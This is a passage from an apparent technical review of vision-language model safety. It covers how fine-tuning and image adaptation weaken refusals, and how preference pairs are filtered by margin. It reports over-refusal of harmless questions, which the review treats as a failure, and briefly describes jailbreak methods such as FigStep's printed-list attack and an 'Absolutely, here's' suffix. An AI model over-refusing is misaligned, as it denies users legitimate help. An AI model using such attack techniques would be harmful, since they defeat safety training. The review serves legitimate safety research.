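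Gulati and Raval fine-tuned the rank-128 model a second time, on about 2,000 safe examples from BeaverTails-V, which lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8. They also tried activation steering, which computes the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' internal activations and subtracts it as the fine-tuned model generates text. The best setting lowered the score to 50.4, but the same strength applied five layers later left it at 69.1. Steering also requires a copy of the original model, and anyone who has one could instead retrain it on better data.

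### Removing the harmful examples

These experiments show that plainly harmful targets can do a lot of damage, but not whether such targets explain why ordinary VLMs are less safe than the language models inside them. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, using LLaVA-1.5, whose language model is Vicuna. They ran Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, over LLaVA's roughly 665,000 instruction-tuning examples, and it flagged 247, or about one in 2,700. They then retrained LLaVA without the flagged examples, which included sexual content, insults to religions and jailbreak prompts.

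The two tests used text only. AdvBench was run with and without a suffix telling the model to begin its reply with "Absolutely, here's". XSTest has 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Model | AdvBench ASR | AdvBench with suffix, ASR | XSTest unsafe, ASR |
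|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, before learning images | 3.3% | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| LLaVA, all weights trained | 6.5% | 78.3% | 26.5% |
| The same, cleaned data | 5.8% | 73.3% | 22.5% |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 10.6% | 82.3% | 31.0% |
| The same, cleaned data | 6.0% | 76.0% | 21.5% |

Cleaning undid between 21% and 86% of the increase in ASR across two model sizes, both training methods and all three tests, with a median just under half. That is a surprisingly large effect for removing 247 examples, and some of it could be chance. A four-point change on XSTest is eight answers, and Zong and colleagues didn't retrain with 247 random examples removed for comparison. But ASR was lower after cleaning in all twelve comparisons, so cleaning probably did help.

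The LoRA models were less safe than the fully trained ones before cleaning and about equally safe afterwards. Zong and colleagues infer that LoRA learns more readily from a few harmful examples. In their survey, Ye and colleagues report the opposite tendency, that safety falls further when training updates more parameters, and Gulati and Raval's rank results agree with them. The comparisons aren't equivalent, because developers usually choose a higher learning rate for LoRA than for full training. The number of trainable parameters alone is a poor guide to the risk.

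Llama-Guard may have missed some harmful examples, which could account for the remaining loss. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered more thoroughly. They used a newer Llama-Guard on the questions and answers and a separate detector on the images, and discarded any example that either flagged. They then used the rest to teach LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a text model with extensive safety training, to handle images.

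After adaptation, the model's average attack success rate (ASR) on two text-only safety tests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and its ASR on three tests with images was 96.2%. Its general language ability hardly changed. Lee and colleagues conclude that adaptation itself erodes safety, even when the data are safe.

Their result rules out obviously harmful examples as the main cause, but it doesn't show how much filtering helped, because the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the unfiltered data. Some of the lost refusals were also overcautious ones, as both LLaMA-2 Chat and LLaVA became more willing to answer harmless questions as well as harmful ones. LLaMA-2 Chat refused 68.0% of XSTest's harmless questions before adaptation and 19.6% afterwards. In Zong and colleagues' tests, LLaVA answered 91.2% of the harmless questions, compared with Vicuna's 74.0%.

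Lee and colleagues also found that freezing layers 6 to 14 of the language model during adaptation preserved some of its safety, mostly on text, while freezing other layers helped less. Freezing changes which weights can be updated but not the data, so this result supports their view that the adaptation process matters. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless data also weakens the safety of models that process sound.

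### Wrong refusals that lowered attack success

If harmful examples aren't the main problem, the cause may be a lack of refusals. Visual instruction data almost never contain them, so a model can learn to answer every question about a picture. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) call this "compliance bias" in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*.

Wang, Guan and colleagues started from VLGuard, the safety dataset that Zong and colleagues built after their cleaning experiment. It has 2,000 training images and about 3,000 question-and-answer pairs. GPT-4V wrote the refusals for the unsafe pairs, with explanations. Wang, Guan and colleagues altered one feature of the dataset at a time, added 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples and fine-tuned four LLaVA models. One version replaced the images with random harmless ones, and another replaced the detailed replies with a single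 refusal sentence.

Finally, they dropped VLGuard and instead used 2,000 harmless questions from LLaVA-Med, a medical image dataset, replacing each answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". These mislabelled examples made up 29% of the training set, and the other 5,000 examples were ordinary ones. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. FigStep is an attack that prints a harmful request in the image as a list with blank items and asks the model to fill them in.

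| Fine-tuning data | MM-SafetyBench ASR | FigStep ASR | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| VLGuard and ordinary data | 0.2% | 0.0% | 77.2% |
| The same, unrelated images | 0.2% | 0.0% | 79.2% |
| The same, one refusal sentence | 0.1% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| VLGuard without ordinary data | 0.1% | 0.0% | 52.0% |
| Refused medical questions and ordinary data | 5.6% | 0.2% | 90.4% |

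The images and the explanations made almost no difference to ASR on this model. The one clear exception among the four models was the LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama-3-8B, which still had a FigStep ASR of 38.4% with unrelated images, compared with zero for ordinary VLGuard.

The ASR figures treat any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, which inflates the starting ASR. Zhang and colleagues, who counted only unsafe replies, put LLaVA-1.5's ASR on MM-SafetyBench at 20.5%. The 96.4% figure therefore reflects how rarely the model refuses more than how often it gives unsafe replies.

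Wang, Guan and colleagues argue that the model's safety training was obscured rather than lost. After training on 29% refusals, the model refused about 94% of the MM-SafetyBench requests and almost none of the ordinary LLaVA questions. If it could no longer recognise harmful requests, it should have refused about 29% of both. The medical examples had taught it nothing about crime or violence, so it must have learned to recognise those requests in earlier training.

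But the model might also have learned to answer whatever looked like the ordinary examples and refuse the rest. It answered 99.9% of questions from the same collection as those 5,000 examples, but only 88.4% of questions from MMInstruct, a different set of harmless image questions. The original model answered every question in both sets. Wang, Guan and colleagues suggest that the medical data contained many requests to describe an image, so the model learned to refuse similar requests. FigStep's printed lists look nothing like the ordinary data, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the model's success on FigStep. Testing the model on harmless requests printed in the same format would help show how much.

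The claim that curated data is unnecessary holds only when refusals make up a large share of the training set. When Wang, Guan and colleagues mixed wrong refusals into LLaVA's full instruction data at 2%, ASR was still 58.9% on MM-SafetyBench and 99.4% on FigStep. Raising the share to 5% didn't help. Zong and colleagues had mixed VLGuard into the same stage at 0.3%, and ASR on FigStep fell to zero. So relevant refusals seem far more effective than arbitrary ones when the model sees few of them.

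Training on the 2,000 bad answers lowered the attack success rate (ASR), but the model responded worse to harmless questions about images. This harm barely shows up in results on XSTest, which is text-only.

Even correct refusals can teach a model the wrong rule. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that a VLGuard-trained model refused nearly half of the safe instructions it received with a plain white image. The model had apparently learned to associate images themselves with refusal. *Safety Mirage* (2025) also argues that spurious correlations undermine this kind of training. As a remedy, it proposes machine unlearning, which removes selected learned behaviour from a model.

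### The same model with and without a picture

Another explanation is that the fault lies in how the model processes images. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful text requests, each paired with a harmless image that isn't needed to answer the request. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the requests with these images, 56.9% with a blank image, and 1.9% with no image.

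The weights are the same in all three conditions, so the model can still refuse these requests. Liu, Shang and colleagues found that adding any image, even a meaningless one, moves the model's internal state to a region where the text model's safety training doesn't carry over well. Their remedy needs no further training. For each request, they compute the last token's internal state once with a blank or noisy image and once with text alone, then use the difference to shift the state for the real image back towards the text-only one. The final formula subtracts this difference where the derivation adds it, presumably by mistake. The method lowered the unsafe rate from 61.5% to 3.2%, but also lowered the score on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by about two points.

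The image matters less when the text is already a working jailbreak. On jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, the unsafe rate was 21.5% with an image and 12.7% without. Zong et al. and Lee et al. also measured safety losses on text-only prompts, which a shift caused by images can't explain.

*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) also argues that the language model still has its safety knowledge, but attributes the safety failures to "risk signal dilution", in which signs of danger in the picture fade as they pass through the model's layers. Its method strengthens those signs in 0.5–1% of the visual tokens, again without training. Dilution could help explain attacks that put the harm in the image, but not the blank-image result, because a blank image contains no danger signs to dilute.

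None of this rules out the training data as part of the cause. If nearly every training example with an image has a compliant answer, the model may have learned to associate the shifted internal state with compliance. Compliance bias in the data and the shift in the model's internal state could then be two descriptions of the same fault.

### What cleaning can and cannot repair

Deleting harmful targets stops a model from learning them, and the LLaVA retraining suggests this is worth doing even when they are very rare. But deletion doesn't add refusals that the dataset lacks. Removing 247 harmful examples lowered the fully trained 7B model's ASR on unsafe XSTest questions from 26.5% to 22.5%, while adding VLGuard to the original data lowered it to 4.0%.

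The added examples also need to include images. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on a text-only safety dataset, and its AdvBench ASR fell to zero while its FigStep ASR stayed at 87.0%. Lee and colleagues found the same with preference pairs when they applied DPO to Tulu-2-VL, a VLM whose language model had no earlier preference training. On tests with images, text-only safety pairs lowered its average ASR from 95.4% to 90.8%, while SPA-VL's pairs lowered it to 14.0%. Most of that difference would presumably remain even if the text pairs were perfectly labelled.

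Training on SPA-VL's pairs also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions from 14.4% to 42.0%. Supervised training on VLGuard after adaptation reduced a different model's attack success rate on image tests to 0.7%, but that model then refused 73.2% of the harmless questions. Lee and colleagues got a better balance by averaging its weights with those of a more helpful model in a 4:6 ratio.

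A cleaning rule that suits supervised data can damage a preference dataset. Zong et al. and Lee et al. discarded examples that a classifier flagged as unsafe. In a preference dataset, the pairs that teach refusal most directly include an unsafe answer on purpose, marked "rejected". Applying the same rule to SPA-VL would delete those pairs and keep mainly the ones with two safe answers. A filter for preference data therefore has to check whether the harmful answer is marked "chosen" or "rejected".

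## Selecting pairs by margin

A margin is one way to make that check, because its sign shows whether a scorer agrees with the label. An annotator is less likely to mix up two answers when one is much better, so a pair with a large positive margin probably has the right label.

Nobody can observe how much better one answer is than another, so the margin comes from a scorer, either a reward model or a model after some preference training. A large positive margin means only that the scorer rates the answer labeled as preferred much higher than the other. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, and the scorer's errors are independent of the label errors. If the scorer is right 95% of the time when its margin is large in either direction, only 1.3% of the pairs with large positive margins have wrong labels. As with the order swap in SPA-VL, this selection doesn't remove errors that the scorer shares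 with the labels.

### Two margins, one probability

*Less is More* (Deng et al., NeurIPS 2025) gives a further reason to prefer large margins. It models the reward as a weighted sum of the answer's features and shows that label errors pull the fitted weights towards zero. This is the same weakening that random flips cause in DPO. Selecting large margins has the opposite effect, because a measured margin includes the error. The largest margins therefore tend to belong to pairs where the error happened to favour the chosen answer, and a model trained on them learns preferences that are too strong.

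Deng and colleagues hope that this inflation will offset the shrinkage, but the two are not guaranteed to cancel exactly. If one simple rule fits every label that remains after selection, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend regularisation or early stopping.

Their selection method, BeeS, has so far been tested only on text-only models. It first trains a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset. Comparing this model with the version before DPO gives an implicit margin for every pair. A small model is good enough because implicit margins from models of different sizes agree closely. An off-the-shelf reward model with 8 billion parameters then supplies the external margins.

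The two margins have different scales, so BeeS converts each margin $M_i$ to a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and combines the results:

$$p_i = \frac{\text{clip}(M_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{p_{\text{ext}}\,p_{\text{imp}}}{p_{\text{ext}}\,p_{\text{imp}} + (1-p_{\text{ext}})(1-p_{\text{imp}})}$$

Clipping replaces any margin below $L$ with $L$ and any margin above $U$ with $U$. Deng and colleagues use $L = -2$ and set $U$ so high that very few pairs exceed it. They rank the pairs by $P$ and train on the top-ranked ones, excluding pairs with negative margins.

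$P$ is only a score for ranking, although it is meant to be the probability that the label is right. If $U$ is 8, a margin of zero gives $p_i = 0.2$, but the probability should be 0.5 because the scorer has no preference.

Deng and colleagues call the rule strict because a low margin from either source lowers a pair's combined score. If one scorer gives $p_i = 0$, $P$ is zero unless the other gives exactly 1. Otherwise, a high value can offset a low one, so 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, as do two values of 0.5. The formula also assumes that the two scorers make independent errors, so if both favour long answers, it counts that preference twice.

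### Results against random selection and full data

In the first experiment, Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on subsets of 2,000 pairs, 2% to 3% of each dataset, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, and HH is the helpfulness and harmlessness data called HH-RLHF above. The table gives win rates.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
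| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest external margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with the most negative margins were by far the worst to train on, which suggests that many of their labels are wrong or misleading. This problem did not show up in the training loss, which fell as fast on these pairs as on those with the most positive margins, presumably because a set of reversed preferences can be as consistent as a set of correct ones. Pairs with margins near zero were mostly a little worse than randomly selected pairs.

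Selecting by implicit margin did worse than random selection on TL;DR, and selecting by external margin did slightly worse than random on HH. Deng and colleagues attribute the HH result to data unlike what the reward model was trained on. BeeS was at or near the top on all three datasets.

Some of BeeS's lead over the full dataset, however, has nothing to do with bad labels. On TL;DR, 2,000 random pairs also beat the full set, by ten points, although a random sample should contain the same share of errors, so training for less time must have helped. On HH, the dataset most closely related to safety, the full set did about as well as BeeS. If removing noise were the main benefit, HH should have gained more than UltraFeedback, because Pan and colleagues estimated that HH was much noisier, though their estimate is doubtful.

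A second, more convincing experiment kept 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data, and tested Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to 805 general questions with GPT-4's. The "Base" model had only basic instruction training, while "Instruct" is Meta's finished chat model. The Instruct model wrote the answers in Llama-UltraFeedback. These win rates are adjusted for answer length.

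| Model and dataset | Random 10% | BeeS 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, UltraFeedback | 12.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.7% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | 11.6% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback | 31.5% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

Here the random subset always did worse than the full set, so shorter training can't explain why BeeS did better. BeeS beat random selection by 5 to 10 points and the full set by 1.4 to 4.0 points. Without the length adjustment, its lead over the full set was about 4 points every time.

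With 805 questions, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and Deng and colleagues didn't repeat any training runs. The smallest gains could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why there was a gain in all four settings. Mistral-7B gained 8.0 points over full-data training and Qwen-2.5-7B gained 6.5, while the larger Qwen-2.5-14B gained only 0.2.

Overconfidence was a problem in practice. When Deng and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.01 and trained for two epochs on pairs selected by a single margin, the models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and win rates fell by more than ten points. The log-probability Mistral assigned to the chosen answers dropped from −400 to −1,400. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one epoch avoided these problems.

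### A filter that cuts both ends

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) filters preference pairs for VLMs, but to reduce hallucination rather than improve safety. The model being trained writes both answers, and the label depends on how well it could see the picture, not on a human or AI judge.

In one kind of pair, the chosen answer comes from the image plus an enlarged crop of the important region, and the rejected answer comes from the image with that region partly erased. In the other, the chosen answer comes from the clear image, using a decoding method that favours words the image supports, and the rejected answer comes from a noisy copy. These labels can be wrong because a model may guess correctly from a damaged image or make a mistake with a clear one.

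The filter keeps a pair if both answers have a perplexity below 2.5 and the reference log-probability margin lies between −0.174 and 0.208, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to the starting model. The filter kept 5,446 of 5,733 pairs (95%). The margin condition alone removes about 5% by design, so the perplexity condition can have removed almost no others.

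The margins are much smaller than those in the earlier examples, apparently because they are averaged per token. The paper's formula uses whole-answer probabilities, but the average perplexities of 1.76 and 1.79 imply a per-token difference of 0.017, which equals the reported average margin.

BeeS and this filter treat large margins differently because they measure different things. A large external or implicit margin means that a scorer rates the chosen answer as better, while a large reference margin means only that the starting model was already more likely to write it. Zhang, Li and colleagues consider pairs at either extreme of the reference margin less useful for training. If the margin is very large, the model already favours the chosen answer and has little to learn from the pair. A strongly negative margin means that the model is much less likely to write the chosen answer than the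 rejected one, so the pair may be hard to learn from or its label may be reversed.

They also argue that DPO's gradient vanishes when the reference model gives the chosen answer almost no probability. This isn't true at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight.

Zhang, Li and colleagues checked the filter against human answers that came with the source images, one good and one bad for each question. Qwen3-Max, a large language model, compared both answers in each pair with the human answers. It marked a pair invalid if the chosen answer was close to the bad human answer or scored lower than the rejected one. It flagged 510 pairs, including 236 of the 287 that the filter had removed. Removing 287 pairs at random would have caught about 26 of the flagged pairs.

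This hit rate is good but slightly puzzling. The filter removed about 143 pairs from each end of the range, so at least 90 or so of those at the top must have been invalid, even though the model strongly favoured their chosen answers. The paper doesn't report results for each end separately. The filter also left 274 flagged pairs in the data, so the share of invalid pairs fell from 8.9% to 5.0%.

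The full method raised LLaVA-1.5's score on MMHal-Bench from 1.97 to 2.43, but we don't know whether the filter contributed, because the tests that remove one component at a time don't include a run without it.

### Six pairs under four rules

The differences between the rules are easier to follow on a small example. All the margins below are invented.

1. Clean and easy: the request is for a birthday card containing a threat. The starting model already refuses, and the refusal is "chosen".
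2. Clean and hard: the request is for a mildly insulting card. The refusal is "chosen", but the starting model prefers to write the card.
3. Ambiguous: both answers are good refusals.
4. Flipped: this is pair 1 with the labels swapped, so every margin changes sign.
5. Length-biased: the judge chose a long, polished harmful answer over a short refusal. The reward model and the small DPO model share the judge's taste.
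6. Image-dependent: the text asks for help with "one of these" and the picture shows a cruel card. The refusal is correctly "chosen". The reward model reads only the text and sees no reason to refuse, but the DPO model can see the picture.

| Pair | Label right? | External margin | Implicit margin | Reference margin per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean and easy | Yes | +6 | +7 | +0.25 |
| 2. Clean and hard | Yes | +1 | −1 | −0.10 |
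| 3. Ambiguous | No better answer | +0.5 | 0 | +0.01 |
| 4. Flipped | No | −6 | −7 | −0.25 |
| 5. Length-biased | No | +5 | +4 | +0.08 |
| 6. Image-dependent | Yes | −3 | +4 | −0.05 |

Two of the rules keep a pair if a single margin is at least 3. The third rule, BeeS with $L = -2$ and $U = 8$, keeps the two highest-ranked pairs. For pair 1, it combines the converted margins of 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.97. The fourth rule keeps pairs whose reference margins fall within Zhang, Li and colleagues' range.

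| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin | BeeS ($P$) | Central reference margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean and easy | Keep | Keep | Keep (0.97) | Remove |
| 2. Clean and hard | Remove | Remove | Remove (0.05) | Keep |
| 3. Ambiguous | Remove | Remove | Remove (0.08) | Keep |
| 4. Flipped | Remove | Remove | Remove (0) | Remove |
| 5. Length-biased | Keep | Keep | Keep (0.78) | Keep |
| 6. Image-dependent | Remove | Keep | Remove (0) | Keep |

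All four rules catch the plain flip. The central range catches it only because the flipped pair's margin is extreme, and it removes the correctly labeled version for the same reason. A milder flip, such as pair 2 with its labels swapped, would have a reference margin of +0.10 and would be kept.

Every rule keeps the length-biased pair, which makes up half of what BeeS selects. A second scorer didn't help with this pair because both scorers made the same error. It did harm on pair 6, because the reward model had no access to the image and rejected a correct label.

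A filter designed for safety can do better on pair 5. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which works with text models, scores each answer for risk and keeps a pair only if the two scores are far enough apart and the chosen answer is itself safe enough. The second condition is essential because the published formula uses the absolute gap between the scores, so a flipped pair with a large gap would pass the first. With an accurate text classifier, this filter would keep pairs 1 and 2 and remove pairs 4 and 5. It would still lose pair 6, because both answers look harmless without the picture.

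It would also discard a lot of data. MD-Judge marked only 42.2% of SPA-VL's rejected answers as unsafe, so a strict version that required a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one could keep at most 42.2% of the pairs. Most of the discarded pairs would have two safe answers, and such pairs train the model to be helpful.

### Are hard pairs worth keeping?

Researchers disagree about examples like Pair 2, which is correctly labeled and covers a request that the model currently handles badly. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that such pairs can still do harm if they are too difficult for the model to learn. Across four text models and two datasets, they found that overly difficult examples significantly reduced performance.

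Selective DPO measures a pair's difficulty by its validation loss, the loss under a scoring model that hasn't trained on that pair. A higher DPO loss means a lower implicit margin, so ranking pairs by this loss is equivalent to ranking them by the scoring model's implicit margin. Selective DPO trains on the easier half of the data, and it raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9–16% compared with ordinary DPO.

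To test whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. This brought only marginal gains, and they conclude that difficult pairs aren't necessarily errors. The test rules out the possibility that nearly all of those labels were wrong. But if about half were wrong, reversing them all would still leave about half wrong and give much the same result. The 2,000 most negative pairs in Deng and colleagues' experiment were a smaller and more extreme group, and training on them did serious damage. Real errors are probably concentrated at that extreme, with a larger number of hard or ambiguous pairs above them.

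Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that DPO handles hard pairs badly. They count a pair as harder when the language model that labelled the data gave its two answers closer ratings. When they trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 easy, medium or hard pairs from UltraFeedback, performance fell steadily as difficulty increased. They suspect that two similar answers produce unstable gradients, which can lower the probability of both.

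MixDPO, their remedy, changes the loss for those pairs. It first trains with DPO on pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, from easiest to hardest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers of the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the data, and ignores the rejected answers. The table shows win rates for LLaMA-3-8B on two benchmarks and a score out of ten on the third.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
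|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

Pang and colleagues write that MixDPO consistently outperforms the baselines, but it scores nearly four points below ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard. In the comparison most relevant here, fine-tuning on the hard pairs after the DPO stage, rather than discarding them, notably improved the length-adjusted win rate but somewhat lowered the unadjusted one. Part of the benefit may therefore be that the extra stage makes answers shorter.

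The gain is also fragile. When Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, to imitate errors in the ratings, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. That is below ordinary DPO, so the swap erased the whole improvement on this measure. They still present the result as a sign of robustness because it is comparable to the baselines.

Their figures for Selective DPO are hard to reconcile with the original ones. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Selective DPO had an unadjusted win rate of 1.1%, compared with 20.3% for ordinary DPO. A gap this large suggests that the training run failed and that the result is not a fair test of the method.

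The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that DPO on the hardest pairs is harmful, and neither shows that DPO benefits from them in a model of this size. Gao, Li and colleagues found that larger models cope better with difficult examples, and Deng and colleagues' results suggest the same of better-trained models. On Llama-UltraFeedback, a subset of pairs with very similar chosen and rejected answers beat a random subset by 3.4 points for the Instruct model but did slightly worse than random for the Base model.

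"Hard" also has two meanings here. Pang and colleagues measure difficulty by the rating gap, which can't be negative, so their hardest pairs are near ties, like pair 3. Validation loss is highest when the model strongly prefers the rejected answer, as with pair 4. Fine-tuning on the chosen answer of a near tie is fairly safe, because the two answers are about equally good even if the label is wrong, but fine-tuning on pair 4's chosen answer would teach the model to write the threat. Before using MixDPO on safety data, developers would need to check that the chosen answers are safe, since two harmful answers can have nearly equal ratings.

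### Thresholds, shared errors and computing cost

BeeS keeps 2–10% of the data in fixed datasets, Selective DPO keeps 50% and P²-DPO keeps 95%. None of these percentages is based on an estimate of how many labels are wrong. A percentile cut like P²-DPO's removes 5% of the data whether all the labels are correct or half are wrong.

Small changes to the threshold can greatly affect the win rate. When Pang and colleagues raised theirs from 0.5 to 1.5, which moved about half the pairs to supervised fine-tuning, the unadjusted win rate fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, below the 10.2% the model had scored before any preference training.

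Thresholds don't carry over between datasets either. Zhang, Li and colleagues used a related measure of how strongly the starting model favours the chosen answer. It averaged 12.4 and 45.6 for their two kinds of pair but −58.5 for human-corrected pairs. Refusals written by people or other models may be just as unlikely under a VLM that rarely refuses. A fixed cut-off from one dataset could therefore remove the pairs that teach refusal.

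Selecting from a single ranking of a whole safety dataset can also leave some categories with few or no pairs. Ten per cent of SPA-VL would be about 9,300 pairs, or 176 for each of its 53 kinds of harm if the selection were even. But a scorer tends to give small margins on subjects it handles poorly, so those categories would shrink the most. Selecting the top pairs within each category would prevent this, but it would also keep some weaker pairs.

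Errors that the scorer shares with the data are harder to deal with. Suppose again that 80% of the labels are flipped in one of the 53 categories. The 2,000 random pairs that train the small BeeS model would include about 38 from that category, about 30 of them flipped. If the model learns from them at all, it will probably learn the wrong preference and give the flipped pairs positive implicit margins. A separately trained reward model might identify the flipped pairs, but reward models also disagree with each other. Deng and colleagues found that pairs with the largest possible margin under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another that performed similarly on a public leaderboard.

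The compute needed to select pairs depends mostly on which margin you use. Pang and colleagues report that computing the losses for Selective DPO on UltraFeedback took 20 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with 40 minutes to train on the full dataset. Rating gaps need no extra compute if the labelling process recorded ratings, as VLFeedback's did, but SPA-VL records only which answer won. Reference margins need almost no extra compute, because DPO uses the reference model's log-probabilities anyway. BeeS requires a short training run and a pass over every pair with three models, which is worthwhile mainly if developers reuse the selected pairs for several models.

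### The gap in multimodal safety

There seems to be no published test of margin selection on multimodal safety pairs. A useful test would train the same VLM on all the pairs, on a random subset and on a margin-selected subset of equal size, then measure attack success on image prompts and refusals of harmless ones. It could also compare removing pairs with DA-DPO's method for VLMs, which reweights pairs by difficulty.

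Datasets with contrasting pictures would be hard to filter by margin. Wu and colleagues train on ContraSafe-VL with ordinary DPO plus an image-contrast loss, which is like Wang and colleagues' but uses the contrasting picture instead of a cropped one. A margin filter could go wrong in the DPO part.

Suppose a reward model that reads only text scores helping 3 points higher than refusing. With the harmless picture, helping is "chosen" and the external margin is +3. With the dangerous picture, refusing is "chosen" and the margin for the same two answers is −3. A filter that keeps large margins would keep the first pair and delete the second. Across the dataset, the remaining labels would all be correct, but DPO would train mostly on examples where helping is right.

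Before filtering, developers could check whether the scorer ignores the image by scoring the same answer with each picture. If the two scores are always equal, they shouldn't use the scorer's margins to decide which of these pairs to keep.

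## Selection by other signals, and reweighting instead of removal

A margin shows only whether a scorer agrees with a label. Developers can also select pairs by their similarity to the data they care about, or by how much training on those pairs would improve results on a separate set of examples. Alternatively, they can keep every pair and weight some more heavily than others in training. Four of the five studies discussed here trained VLMs, and the other trained text-only models. None measured refusals or harmful answers, so their results on hallucination and general ability are only indirect evidence about safety.

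### Similarity to the target data

In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues trained a reward model for images partly on text, because text preference data is plentiful and image preference data is scarce. Starting from LLaVA-1.5-7B, they trained first on text pairs from UltraFeedback, then on image pairs with a written caption in place of each picture, and finally on about 83,000 pairs with the pictures themselves. They then used the reward model either to pick the best of eight answers from a VLM or to train the VLM by reinforcement learning.

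In each of the first two stages, they used only the pairs most similar to the next stage's data. To measure similarity, they briefly trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs and computed the gradient of the loss for each candidate pair, which is the direction in which that pair would move the weights. They then compared gradients using optimal transport, the lowest total cost of reshaping one distribution into another when moving mass further costs more. A candidate with gradient $g_i$ gets the score

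$$c_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{OT}(g_i, g_j)$$

where the $g_j$ are the gradients of $n = 5{,}000$ pairs from the next stage. Low scores are better. (The paper defines OT as the sum of the transport plan, but with normalised weights that sum is always the same, so it presumably means the plan's cost.) They kept 20,000 of more than 340,000 text pairs, and 10,000 caption pairs.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. AMBER's hallucination rate is the share of image descriptions that mention something absent from the picture, and LLaVA-Bench scores answers to 60 open-ended questions.

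| Text and caption pairs used | AMBER, best of eight | AMBER, reinforcement learning | LLaVA-Bench, best of eight | LLaVA-Bench, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 29.1% | 73.6 | 72.8 |
| All | 25.1% | 32.2% | 80.6 | 75.2 |
| Random selection | 26.9% | 24.3% | 77.2 | 74.2 |
| Most similar | 23.9% | 23.4% | 82.0 | 78.3 |

Selecting text pairs by similarity beat selecting them at random in every comparison. But with reinforcement learning, most of the drop in hallucination came from using fewer text pairs. Random selection cut the hallucination rate from 32.2% to 24.3%, and selecting by similarity lowered it by another 0.9 points. The same method also improved DPO, lowering the AMBER rate from 22.2% to 17.6%, but that test didn't include a random selection for comparison.

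Gradient similarity might catch some label flips, because a flipped pair's gradient points away from the gradients of correctly labelled pairs on the same subject. Wang, Gan and colleagues didn't test this. Their method keeps every image pair, so it can't clean the image data. If the image pairs reward long answers, the method will tend to select text pairs that also reward long answers.

The image stage would probably be essential for safety. Lee and colleagues found that text-only safety pairs barely reduced attacks that used images. Here too, a reward model trained without image pairs did worse, especially in reinforcement learning.

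### Influence on a validation set

The influence of a training pair is how much it changes the model's loss on a separate validation set. Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model without each pair in turn. The usual shortcut multiplies two gradients:

$$\text{IF}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; d)$$

Here $\ell(\theta;d)$ is the loss on pair $d$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation set. If the product is positive, a small training step on $d$ also lowers the validation loss.

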